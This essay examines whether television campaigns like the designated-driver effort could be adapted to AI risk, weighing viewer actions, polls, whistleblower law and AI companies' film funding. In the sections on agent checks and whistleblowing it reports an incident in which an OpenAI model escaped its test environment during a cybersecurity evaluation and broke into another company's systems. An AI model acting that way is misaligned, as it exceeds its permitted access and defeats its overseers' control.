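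Ordinary health campaigns provide a wider body of evidence. Wakefield, Loken and Hornik (2010), in *Use of mass media campaigns to change health behaviour*, reviewed research on subjects from smoking to organ donation. Most of it concerns advertising, so it applies to drama only indirectly. They conclude that campaigns do better when other measures run alongside them, when people can get the services and products they need, and when the act is single or occasional, such as a vaccination, rather than a daily habit. Rival marketing, addiction and social norms often weaken the effects. They report "mixed conclusions" for designated-driver campaigns, relying on the review by Ditter and colleagues, so Hollywood's favourite precedent is not among their clear successes.

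Sabido, like Wakefield and colleagues, also insists on researching the audience before writing anything. That is good advice, but a campaign on any subject can follow it, so it doesn't help in choosing a subject.

### Eight conditions

Together these explanations yield eight conditions. A campaign has to get its message on air, then change some viewers, then change something in the world, and each condition helps mainly with one or two of these steps.

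| Condition | Definition | Helps mainly with |
|---|---|---|
| Performable act | A specific thing an ordinary viewer can do soon after watching | Changing viewers |
| Supporting services | Classes, clinics, hotlines or laws that let people carry out the act and let it have an effect | Changing the outcome |
| Broad agreement on the value | Most viewers, and the institutions that could block the campaign, already accept its aim, even if they don't act on it | Getting on air, changing viewers |
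| Low cost to the script | Writers can include the message without altering the plot or the characters | Getting on air |
| No organised economic opponent | No industry that stands to lose money is working against the message | Getting on air, changing the outcome |
| Few gatekeepers, reached through a respected insider | A handful of people can put the message before most of the audience, and someone they already respect makes the introduction | Getting on air |
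| A source writers trust | Writers believe the adviser's facts and expect to keep control of the story | Getting on air |
| Repetition over years alongside news and law | Viewers meet the same message for two years or more, while news coverage and public policy push the same way | Changing viewers, changing the outcome |

A campaign can do well at one stage and badly at the next, so it could meet all eight conditions and still achieve little if the act it promotes hardly matters. Harvard compares recycling to the designated driver because both acts are sharply defined and easy to depict, and it says that recycling "spread like wildfire" after popular characters took it up. The two acts are much alike for a writer, but recycling a can does far less to solve the problem it addresses than staying sober does.

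### Six cases compared

The table below applies the conditions to six cases. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable. For instance, Sabido was making *Ven Conmigo* himself, so he didn't need to win over sceptical writers.

| Condition | *Ven Conmigo* | Designated driver | HIV storyline | Recycling | Climate on network television | Nuclear episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performable act | Join a class | Choose a driver | Call a hotline | Sort the rubbish | Seldom | None with a direct effect |
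| Supporting services | Free classes and booklets | Few needed, though police helped | CDC hotline | Only where cities collected | Some, such as cooling centres | None |
| Broad agreement | Yes | Yes | Probably, by 2001 | Yes | No | On avoiding war, but not on the policy |
| Low cost to the script | Not relevant | Yes, a line or two | No, a long storyline | Yes, a gesture | Varied | No, a whole episode |
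| No organised economic opponent | Yes | Yes, and brewers helped | Yes | None apparent | Doubtful | None apparent |
| Few gatekeepers and an insider | Televisa's chief executive | Three networks and Tinker | One soap opera | Network heads and Lear | Lear, but networks resisted | One drama's makers |
| Trusted source | Not relevant | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Repetition with news and law | About a year, with a state campaign | Four seasons, with both | Number shown after two episodes | Some years, with city schemes | Little | Little |
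| Main result | More enrolments, cause uncertain | Fewer drinking drivers, cause uncertain | Calls within the hour | Many scenes, effect on viewers unknown | Few scenes, little measurement | A gain in knowledge |

The comparison between recycling and climate is the most revealing, because Lear was behind both efforts and the networks welcomed only the one on recycling. He was still respected in the industry, but viewers disagreed about climate change, and his standing could not make up for that.

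The HIV storyline and the nuclear episode had the same advisers and plenty of screen time, but only the HIV storyline gave viewers something useful to do, and researchers found a change in behaviour only for that storyline. However, the two evaluations measured different things, which weakens the comparison.

Six cases are too few to establish how much each of the eight conditions matters. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 256 possible combinations, and the table has six of them. The conditions also tend to occur together, since a subject on which people agree provokes less opposition and is easier to sell to a network. Most of the cases are famous because they seemed to succeed, and people rarely publish explanations of campaigns that failed unnoticed. Some campaigns may well have met every condition and failed. The explanations also come largely from people who ran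 the campaigns and already knew the results.

In a fairer test, researchers would grade every storyline that Hollywood, Health & Society advises on in a given year before knowing the results, then see which ones led viewers to act. Nobody seems to have done this. The next best thing is to look at a campaign that failed, and at one where the Harvard team tried to repeat its success.

### The campaign against marijuana

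In October 1997 Congress gave the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy about $1 billion over five years to advertise against drugs. For every advertisement the government bought, the network had to donate another of equal value, so the network was in effect selling airtime at half price. The networks disliked this even more when the internet boom brought them advertisers who would pay full price.

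Salon's *Prime-time propaganda* (2000) revealed how the office had placated the networks. From 1998, a network could put anti-drug themes into its sitcoms and dramas in place of some of the advertising time it owed, and then sell that time. An approved half-hour episode counted as three 30-second advertisements on that show, and an hour-long episode as five. Fox submitted two hour-long episodes of *Beverly Hills, 90210* about a character's descent into addiction, and the office valued them at between $500,000 and $750,000 together, which works out to $50,000 to $75,000 per advertisement. *ER* earned NBC $1.4 million. The official in charge put the total benefit to the networks at nearly $25 million by January 2000.

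The office and its contractors also read many of the scripts in advance. In one script for the sitcom *Smart Guy*, two youngsters drinking or taking drugs at a party were originally cool and popular. After a contractor objected, they became losers hiding in a utility room. *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* got no credit for its drug story, which one reader dismissed as "otherworldly nonsense".

This worked as a way of getting on air. By the office's own count, the number of shows with anti-drug themes rose from 32 in March 1999 to 109 the following winter, though the count includes shows that earned no credit. But the writers could not decide whether to trust the source, because almost none knew about the money. Salon interviewed some 20 writers, producers and executives and found perhaps one who knew. John Tinker, an executive producer of *Chicago Hope*, had made an anti-drug episode because one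 of the show's owners asked for it. When he heard about the payments, he said the arrangement "smells manipulative".

The scandal led the office to agree within two weeks to review programmes only after they had aired, though it would still give credit for them, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *White House issues new guidelines for reviewing TV scripts* (2000). The office's director, Barry McCaffrey, denied that it had ever dictated content. The Reporters Committee also reported that network officials later told Congress they had shown the office completed scripts but had never altered them to earn more. Their account and the *Smart Guy* story could both be true, since the writers may have made the change without knowing that money was involved.

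A group that campaigns for legal marijuana complained that the networks had broken the law by not naming a sponsor. In December 2000 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the credits were a form of payment. It took no action because the drug office had not promised credit for any particular episode before its first broadcast, and had turned down a significant number of episodes. By this reasoning, the networks did not have to tell viewers of a first broadcast that the government might pay for it. The commission did warn the networks to name the sponsor when they repeated an episode and already knew they would get credit for it.

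Congress had also ordered an evaluation, which *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) summarises. The results were worse for the campaign than the scandal was. Interviewers questioned 8,117 people aged 9 to 18 and went back to them three more times, finishing in June 2004. More than 94 per cent had seen or heard anti-drug advertising at least monthly, typically two or three times a week. Yet marijuana use stayed the same between 2000 and 2004, and those who had seen more of the advertising were no less likely to use the drug.

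Some of the results even suggested that the campaign did harm. Among young people who saw fewer than four advertisements a month, 82.3 per cent said at the next interview that they definitely intended to avoid marijuana, compared with 78.4 per cent of those who saw 12 or more. The researchers adjusted for many differences between the groups, including their earlier intentions, but a teenager who is becoming curious about drugs may also pay more attention to advertisements about them. The interviews began in September 1999, more than a year after the advertisements did, so there were no measurements from before the campaign. These problems make the apparent harm uncertain, but they give little reason to think that the campaign had a benefit that the study missed.

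The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the evaluation and agreed that it contained no evidence of a benefit. By then Congress had appropriated over $1.2 billion for the campaign, according to GAO's *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006). For 2008, the campaign received $60 million of the $130 million requested.

The evaluation measured exposure to the advertisements but not to the storylines, so the episodes of *ER* and *90210* could have helped, harmed or had no effect. But the campaign as a whole evidently did not succeed, even with access to the networks, years of repetition, strict drug laws and the approval of most parents.

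The campaign's weak point may have been that it gave its audience no new action to take, such as joining a class or choosing a designated driver. The evaluation looked at young people who didn't use marijuana, and they were already doing what the campaign wanted. Hornik and Jacobsohn also suggest that so many warnings may have made drug use seem common, leading some teenagers to conclude that their friends were using marijuana. Designated-driver scenes, in contrast, made responsible behaviour seem normal.

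A change of message may have helped. After the drug office rebranded the campaign, a study by Michael Slater and colleagues found that young people who saw more of the new version were less likely to start using marijuana. In the passage quoted in Drug War Facts' *Evaluation of Revamped Media Campaign*, they also link the new version to a belief that staying off the drug went with independence and ambition. They acknowledge that their data, like those of the first evaluation, are self-reported. However, *Perspectives on drugs*, from the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA), pooled randomised studies of anti-drug media campaigns and found no reduction in use.

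### Harvard tries again with mentoring

In 1997 Jay Winsten's team at Harvard began a second campaign, to recruit adult volunteers as mentors for young people at risk. The team had good reason to think mentors mattered, because an evaluation of the charity Big Brothers Big Sisters had found that mentoring helped prevent drug use and violence among adolescents. The team again enlisted Hollywood writers and producers, along with 17 broadcast and cable networks, and the retired general Colin Powell was the campaign's main spokesman.

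Harvard reports that about 300,000 young people were in formal mentoring programmes in 1997 and 3 million in 2005. If both estimates count the same thing, that is a tenfold increase, larger than any change the designated driver campaign achieved, but it is harder to attribute to television. Federal funding for mentoring rose over the same period, partly because Winsten knew President Clinton, and the national charity MENTOR worked with the campaign throughout. Harvard says only that the campaign "is credited with helping", and offers no comparison group or equivalent of the roadside breath tests.

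The mentoring campaign is still informative because it asked much more of viewers than the designated-driver campaign had in 1988. Mentors have to keep turning up, rather than volunteer for a single evening. Mentoring also needs organisations to recruit volunteers and match them with children, and Winsten's team helped to find money for those organisations. A campaign may therefore be able to build the services it depends on, if it has allies in government and a cause that both parties like. Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama all supported the mentoring campaign.

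It is only a partial repeat, because the same people ran it, with the same contacts and a reputation from their first success. It therefore can't show that a different team could do as well. The number of networks suggests that having only three to deal with was convenient for Harvard but not necessary.

### Which conditions a campaign can do without

Having an act that viewers can perform comes closest to being a necessary condition, at least for campaigns that want viewers to do something. Wherever there is good evidence that viewers changed their behaviour, they had something definite to do, such as calling a number or taking an HIV test. Drama can inform people without giving them an act to perform, as the nuclear episode did. It may also shift opinion on public spending, if the *Grey's Anatomy* experiment on heat holds up, but somebody else then has to turn that opinion into policy.

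A campaign needs supporting services only when the behaviour it promotes depends on them. A group of friends with a car can choose a designated driver without any. Cervical cancer screening does depend on services, and Wakefield and colleagues report that publicity for it raised attendance where screening was organised and easy to get, but had little or no detectable effect where it wasn't.

Broad agreement seems to matter most to commercial broadcasters, who have audiences and advertisers to lose. Sabido made serials about family planning without it, but he had the backing of Televisa's chief executive, and the Mexican state had recently come to support family planning. Agreement also affects how much a message can influence viewers. In the family planning research that Wakefield and colleagues reviewed, demand for contraception rose most among people who were already considering it, and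 the evidence that campaigns influenced anyone else was less convincing.

The drug office showed that money can take the place of a trusted source, an insider and a message that takes up little of the script, though the drama suffered somewhat. Folb and Rosenthal warn that when networks order writers to take up a cause, the result can be insincere scenes or satire that mocks it. The *Chicago Hope* episode that Tinker made on request fits the warning. After a rave, its young characters suffer a drug death, a rape, a psychosis and a car crash, and someone misses a flight on the space shuttle. Enthusiastic writers can also make room for a message that needs more of the script, as those of *Madam Secretary* did when they gave nuclear weapons a whole season finale. But few shows will do that, so a campaign that aims to appear in 160 programmes probably does need a message that fits into a line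 or two.

Campaigns can also succeed against an organised economic opponent, and tobacco is the clearest example. Wakefield and colleagues rate the evidence for anti-smoking campaigns as strong, although the industry was marketing cigarettes the whole time. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* (Farrelly, Duke and colleagues, 2017) linked a more recent campaign, the Food and Drug Administration's *The Real Cost*, to lower odds that young people would start smoking. However, *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* followed American school leavers into adulthood and found no sign that those with more exposure to such campaigns were less likely to start smoking.

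Anti-smoking campaigners had two advantages over people who lobby screenwriters. They could buy airtime, so they didn't depend on a network's goodwill, and governments were raising tobacco taxes and restricting where people could smoke. Campaigns to reduce drinking, which faced heavy alcohol marketing, have had little success. Harvard probably benefited greatly from choosing a designated-driver message that the drinks industry had no reason to oppose. *A Critical Analysis of Moderation Advertising Sponsored by the Beer Industry* (DeJong, Atkin and Wallack, 1992) notes that one brewer put $15 million into its own moderation campaign in 1990, including designated-driver schemes. That was about 3 per cent of its advertising budget.

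Help from an industry carries risks. Vital Strategies' *How the Alcohol Industry Steers Governments Away from Effective Strategies* (2025) argues that industry-backed campaigns against drink-driving often undermine the ones that work. The cigarette maker Philip Morris paid for advertisements urging parents to talk to their children about smoking. Teenagers with high exposure to these advertisements thought smoking was less harmful and were more likely to intend to smoke.

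How much repetition a campaign needs depends on the change it wants. Showing the AIDS hotline's number after only two episodes of *The Bold and the Beautiful* was enough to make people call. Parents abruptly stopped using children's aspirin when American news media covered its link to Reye's syndrome, a dangerous childhood illness. Messages about habits need to be repeated for longer. Florida ended a successful campaign against teenage smoking after 2001. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) found that smoking was still falling in 2004 but had risen significantly by 2006 among those aged 16 and over, although other changes during those five years could have contributed.

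Repetition also seems to work better when people can see the law being enforced. In North Carolina, the Click It or Ticket campaign combined short bursts of advertising with fines for drivers who weren't wearing seat belts, and belt use rose from 63 to 80 per cent.

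## AI risk: is there an act to show and agreement on it?

The argument against simply copying these campaigns for AI risk is that their successes depended on certain conditions, such as an act that viewers could perform and broad agreement on the aim, and that AI risk lacks some of these conditions.

The first premise is the weaker one, because it rests on a handful of cases and the White House drug office used money in place of several of the conditions. The conclusion is also modest, since producers have adapted Sabido's method to new subjects many times.

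The main objection is that these conditions come from campaigns to change habits, while AI risk needs political support. Each adult who joins a literacy class advances a literacy campaign, but viewers cannot make a company test its models properly by being careful themselves, however many do so. If the danger calls for new laws, a drama succeeds when viewers favour them, even if their own behaviour does not change. The experiment with the heat-wave episode of *Grey's Anatomy* gives this some support, since people who watched it were reportedly more willing to spend public money on cooling centres.

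The objection is right about the goal, but much of the argument still holds. Political support has an effect only when people act on it by voting, writing letters, giving money or otherwise making politicians notice. Supporters also need something definite to support. Viewers can picture a cooling centre, which a city can open next summer at a known cost, much more easily than "safer AI". Most Americans already tell pollsters that they want AI kept under human control, so a drama that only persuaded them of this would add little.

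### Four acts a viewer could copy

| Act | Who could do it | What it depends on | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact a legislator | Almost any voter | A bill still under debate when the episode airs | A great deal if a good law passes, but one letter adds little |
| Back a pause or a treaty | Anyone | Governments willing to agree | Possibly the most, but not soon |
| Report misconduct inside an AI company | People who work there | Legal protection and someone to report to | A great deal in a particular case |
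| Check an AI agent's work before it acts | Anyone who uses one | Time, and software that waits for approval | Fewer everyday errors |

Writing to a legislator takes ten minutes, and a character could easily do it on screen, but it is hard to say what the letter should ask for. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were debating a bill that would require AI companies to show they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A viewer worried about AI might want the federal government to be able to block unsafe models but not want to lose the state laws.

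Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. An episode can take a year to reach the air, so any bill named in the script would probably be dead by then. A general request such as "Call your senator about AI" would not go out of date, but a senator could satisfy it by voting either way.

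A pause or a treaty is a clearer request, and viewers can sign a petition for one right away, but nearly everything after that depends on governments. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage. A treaty would also need other countries, whose citizens may be harder to alarm. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Gallup's own write-up, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), notes high levels of worry in Western countries. Governments do sign treaties that their voters hardly think about, so a treaty is still possible, but a drama for American viewers can't do much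 about opinion elsewhere.

Reporting misconduct would make the best drama of the four. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the choice that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, faced in 2024. He could sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or risk losing nearly $2 million in shares. He refused to sign, and the company backed down when the press covered the story. A writer trained in Sabido's method could turn this into months of television, with a transitional character who keeps putting off the decision while one colleague urges him to sign and another has already resigned.

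Few viewers could do what he did, because few work at an AI company. Showing it could still be worthwhile, since one warning from the right engineer could matter more than a million letters from viewers. But ratings would then be a poor measure of success, and a campaign would do better to find out what AI engineers watch.

### A line for a hospital drama

Checking an AI agent's work is the closest equivalent to using a designated driver. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as sending orders or changing files, instead of only answering questions. More and more people use agents at work, so some viewers could copy the act the next morning.

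In an invented example, an AI agent in a hospital drama has drafted the night's medication orders for a ward, and a tired young doctor is about to let it send them to the pharmacy. "Don't send it yet," says the nurse. "Nobody's read it." The doctor sits down again, reads the orders, and crosses out a blood thinner for a patient who is having surgery at seven. Then they go back to the argument at the center of the episode.

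The exchange takes perhaps fifteen seconds and doesn't change the plot. It presents the check as ordinary good manners between colleagues, much as "No thanks, I'm driving" presented sobriety at a party. One named person is responsible, and everyone else still benefits from the tool, just as the driver's passengers could still drink. A show could repeat the line in an office or a bank without anyone explaining how AI works.

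It would share some of the designated driver's weaknesses. Many groups gave the job to whoever had drunk least, and busy staff may likewise claim to have checked forty orders that they approved without reading. Scenes in which the check finds a mistake would help, but if every check found one, viewers would think the agents useless. DeJong and Wallack's complaint would also apply, because the line puts the burden on the person using the agent and draws attention away from the company that built it. Nobody has tested whether a line like this changes what viewers do.

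The larger problem is that workplace checks address little of AI risk. A careful doctor may remove a bad prescription suggested by AI, but that error is nowhere near a catastrophe. Someone using AI to plan an attack doesn't want a colleague to stop them. Workplace checks also wouldn't have prevented an incident that Sayidali and colleagues describe, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If anyone could have caught that in time, it was people at OpenAI.

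The line might still do some good outside the ward if it strengthened a general expectation that people approve a machine's important actions before it takes them. That is only a hope, and it would take years of repetition to find out whether it works. AI risk therefore partly meets the first condition. Viewers have an easy act that does little about the danger, and the acts that could do much more are vague, slow or open to very few people.

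### Where people can report a danger

An employee who wants to follow Kokotajlo's example needs legal protection, and in August 2026 American law offered little. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, explain that no single federal law covers whistleblowers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Private employees are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws likewise protect only reports of a violation of the law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

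They illustrate the gap with the Hugging Face incident. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned a government body beforehand that the model might escape.

California has gone further than most states with its AI safety law, SB 53, which protects employees who disclose dangers. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that the danger has to be catastrophic, meaning it could kill or injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. An engineer with a worrying test result may not know whether it meets that threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, adds that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection.

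Congress may close the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would protect private-sector employees who report a substantial and specific danger, even if no one has broken the law. Until something like it is in force, insiders who speak up because a drama urged them to could lose their careers, a more serious harm than the wasted time of the teenagers whom the Philippine campaign sent to overloaded hotlines.

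Ordinary viewers have a few places to report AI incidents. SB 53 also requires California's emergency services office to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents, and the non-profit AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone. Both could be useful to researchers and regulators. But a person who reports an AI incident mostly helps others count incidents, whereas callers to the AIDS hotline got information they could use themselves. It therefore seems unlikely that thousands of viewers would file reports after a soap opera episode.

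Federal agencies also generally have to invite public comments before they make a rule, and anyone can send one. But the comment period often lasts only a month or two, so a drama would be unlikely to air during it. A short online message could direct viewers to whichever comment periods were open that week, as long as somebody kept it up to date.

AI risk partly meets the condition that supporting services exist. The easiest acts need few services, as was true of using a designated driver. Reporting from inside a company, which might matter most, needs a law that Congress had not passed as of August.

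### Agreement on the worry and on the remedy

Americans are worried about AI. In a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control.

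*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly selected respondents. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

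In the most striking poll Roser reports, conducted by Quinnipiac in September, 38 per cent of respondents were very concerned, and another 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. He concludes that 73 per cent believe there is such a risk. That may be a little generous, because "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give when a pollster raises the end of humanity, but the 38 per cent who chose the strongest answer are still a large group.

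It is less clear how much of the general worry is about catastrophe. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could sincerely say that AI is moving too fast without having thought about humans losing control of it. People may also hold their opinions loosely. A Pew researcher told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that AI was not at the front of most people's minds, and that around a fifth of respondents chose "not sure" on some questions.

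Party politics could still split the audience, as it did on climate change. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov uses a volunteer panel, a method Roser excluded from his comparison because it can give badly biased results. The gap was much smaller in Pew's survey, where 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. For now, a network executive would have less to fear from a worried character in an AI story than from one in a climate story.

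The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 per cent of Americans, including majorities in both parties, think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but this doesn't show that they agree on what it should do. People who want to make it easier to sue AI companies could give that answer, and so could people who want to ban the most powerful models. Proposals differ even within one party. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes different plans that two Democrats put forward on the same day, one for lawsuits and one for "catastrophic" risks.

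Voters don't have an obvious party to follow on AI either. In Labow's figures, 23 per cent trust the Democrats more on the issue, 21 per cent trust the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trust neither. Many people also want both innovation and human control, which may conflict. About half of adults say that promoting innovation is highly important. If eight in ten say the same of human control, at least three in ten must say it of both, and respondents didn't have to choose between them.

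Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who worked on the Annenberg survey, told ScienceBlog that the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do". This could be an opportunity for drama, because people without a fixed opinion are easier to influence. It also means a writer who picked a remedy would be taking sides in a dispute that has barely started.

Experts don't agree enough to settle the question for the writer. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome that bad. Most wanted more research on reducing the risks, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Some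 have probably changed their minds since. By the autumn of 2026, according to Ortutay and Sanders, even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

Before Harvard's campaign began, most Americans already agreed on both the danger and the act. AI risk partly meets this condition. There is wide agreement that people should stay in control of AI, but no such agreement on a law, a pause or a treaty to keep them in control.

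### A familiar villain

Climate campaigners spent years trying to get their subject mentioned on screen at all. That isn't necessary for AI, because films have shown it threatening the world for decades, and a writer can include a dangerous machine without explaining it. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) points out that *WarGames*, in which a computer nearly starts a third world war, came out in 1983, a year before *The Terminator*.

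AI risk therefore meets the condition of requiring little change to a script, but this helps less than it seems to. The villain writers already use is usually a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers. In the Hugging Face incident, a model broke into another company's systems while taking a test. It need not have been conscious or hated anybody to do this. Viewers who expect hatred may see no danger in a system that is only pursuing a task, and may think the remedy is for a hero to unplug it.

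An adviser can explain all this to a writer, who may agree and still keep the angry robot, as the writer of *Numb3rs* kept his black market in organs. A fifteen-second line about reading an agent's orders avoids this problem because the plot doesn't depend on it, but a whole episode about losing control of AI does not, since an accurate version may leave the writer without a villain.

### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

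A story aimed at a few powerful people could do without most of these conditions. It wouldn't need to show ordinary viewers an act or give them a hotline; it would only need to reach the right person. People who favour this approach usually cite *WarGames*, in which a teenage hacker breaks into the computer of the North American air defence command, mistakes its war simulation for a game, and almost sets off a nuclear war.

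Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, describes how the film's writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, wanted to know whether anyone could get into a military computer by telephone. The press office of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, sent them to Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had been warning about insecure networks since 1967 and had helped design the software for the real air defence computer. Ware told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. Hollywood, Health & Society later advised writers in much the same way, but Ware was not working for a campaign.

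President Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker says the Reagans had been regular guests at his parents' dinner parties, and he rang Nancy Reagan's office to arrange the screening. Four days after the screening, at a meeting about arms control, Reagan described the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey told him a week later, "the problem is much worse than you think."

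Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) describes such systems as highly susceptible to interception. Kaplan writes that the president's question set off the memos and studies that led to the directive.

Other records make the film's part look smaller. President Carter's administration had already issued a policy on protecting telecommunications in 1977. According to a CIA routing sheet of 7 September 1983, attached to a draft of the *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a small group to rewrite the policy. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a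 draft by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The official who filled in the sheet mentions neither the film nor the president.

The NSA had its own reasons for wanting a new policy. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the privacy group EPIC, quotes an internal memo in which an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive. The directive made the NSA responsible for the security of computers across the government, which greatly increased its power. Congress was also taking an interest in computer security, and GAO testimony cites a House subcommittee's report on the subject from April 1984. The film may have contributed to that interest, since lawmakers watched clips of *WarGames* in hearings on the first federal laws against hacking.

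The routing sheet does offer some evidence that the film had an influence. According to the sheet, the new draft covered computers, which significantly changed the scope of the old telecommunications policy. Reagan had asked about computers that summer. But an agency that wanted more power would have added computers anyway, so we can't tell from the draft whose idea it was.

Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, told MEL Magazine that it is "just not true" that films shaped the president's policies on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons. He was talking about arms control, so this doesn't contradict Kaplan's account of computer security. He also agrees that Reagan brought the film up afterwards.

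This history shows that a film can prompt a president to ask a question, and that the question can reach the officials responsible within days. *WarGames* probably sped up the new policy, but the directive might have been written without it, because the officials who wrote it already wanted to replace an old policy. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who supplied Vessey's alarming answer, was also the directive's main author and had once worked for the NSA. He already had a remedy in mind when the president asked.

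It is also a single case, and people remember it because a directive followed. Reagan watched films at Camp David most weekends, and hardly any of them led to one. The screenwriter's parents used to have Reagan to dinner, and no campaign can count on that kind of connection.

People disagreed more about the remedy than about the danger. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to giving a military intelligence agency control over civilian computers, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that cut the NSA's role in civilian systems to technical assistance. The law against hacking lasted longer, and its successor, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, is still in force.

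Senators or the president would learn less from a film made now than from WarGames in 1983. When Reagan described its plot to lawmakers that year, some of them hid smiles, but by September 2026 senators were already negotiating over the power to block unsafe models. A film might still make a senator or the president care more about AI risk. If that politician then asked advisers what to do, they would give several incompatible answers, whereas Reagan got a single answer from Latham.

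## AI risk: access to Hollywood and opposing interests

No industry lost money when a sitcom character chose a designated driver, and brewers even endorsed the idea. AI companies, however, would have reason to oppose a drama about AI risk. They want customers to trust their products and legislators to avoid regulating them, and public fear makes both less likely. They are also putting money into film, so campaigners might have to ask for help from people these companies pay.

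### Films that Google pays for

Google's AI on Screen programme is a direct attempt by an AI company to influence stories about AI. Google announced in *A short film program to explore AI on screen* that it would commission short films over 18 months with Range Media Partners, a Hollywood management and production firm, and that it hoped to turn some of them into features. In *Sweetwater*, one of the shorts, the son of a dead celebrity visits his childhood home and finds an AI that forces him to face his mother's legacy. In *Lucid*, another, an unhappy couple risk everything on a device for sharing dreams. Google's *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute* describes the series as films "about AI, not made with AI".

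Film Stories' *Google launches 'AI on screen' initiative* reports that Google's stated aim was to make AI seem less terrifying, though the announcement doesn't put it in those terms. The announcement invites thrillers and stories about "emotional and ethical dilemmas", which don't sound like promotion. But Google also hopes to "showcase the ways we want to coexist with this technology", and it decides which scripts to fund. It seems unlikely to fund one in which a similar company loses control of a model.

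Google is more open about its aims as a partner in the Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million competition for short films and trailers about "an optimistic, technology-forward future". Google promised to help the grand prize winner turn a three-minute entry into a full-length feature. Entries closed in August 2026. Entrants could use Google's AI video tool, so the contest promotes that product as well as optimism about technology.

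Neither project seems to have measured what viewers think after watching. Short films shown at festivals reach few people, so any influence is probably small until one of them becomes a feature.

### The complaint that films are too dark

The companies and their allies have a case against dystopian films. Peter Diamandis, who founded XPRIZE, says that watching *Star Trek* as a child inspired him to start companies in health, space and education. In Observer's *XPrize's Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood's Dystopian Narrative*, he complains that all of Hollywood's films of recent decades, "from Terminator to Ex Machina to Black Mirror", have shown a dystopian future. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, writes in *Why Hollywood Worries About AI* that he spoke on a panel at the Sundance Film Festival and came away expecting "a lot more Terminator-like movies", which he thinks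 will discourage people from adopting useful AI.

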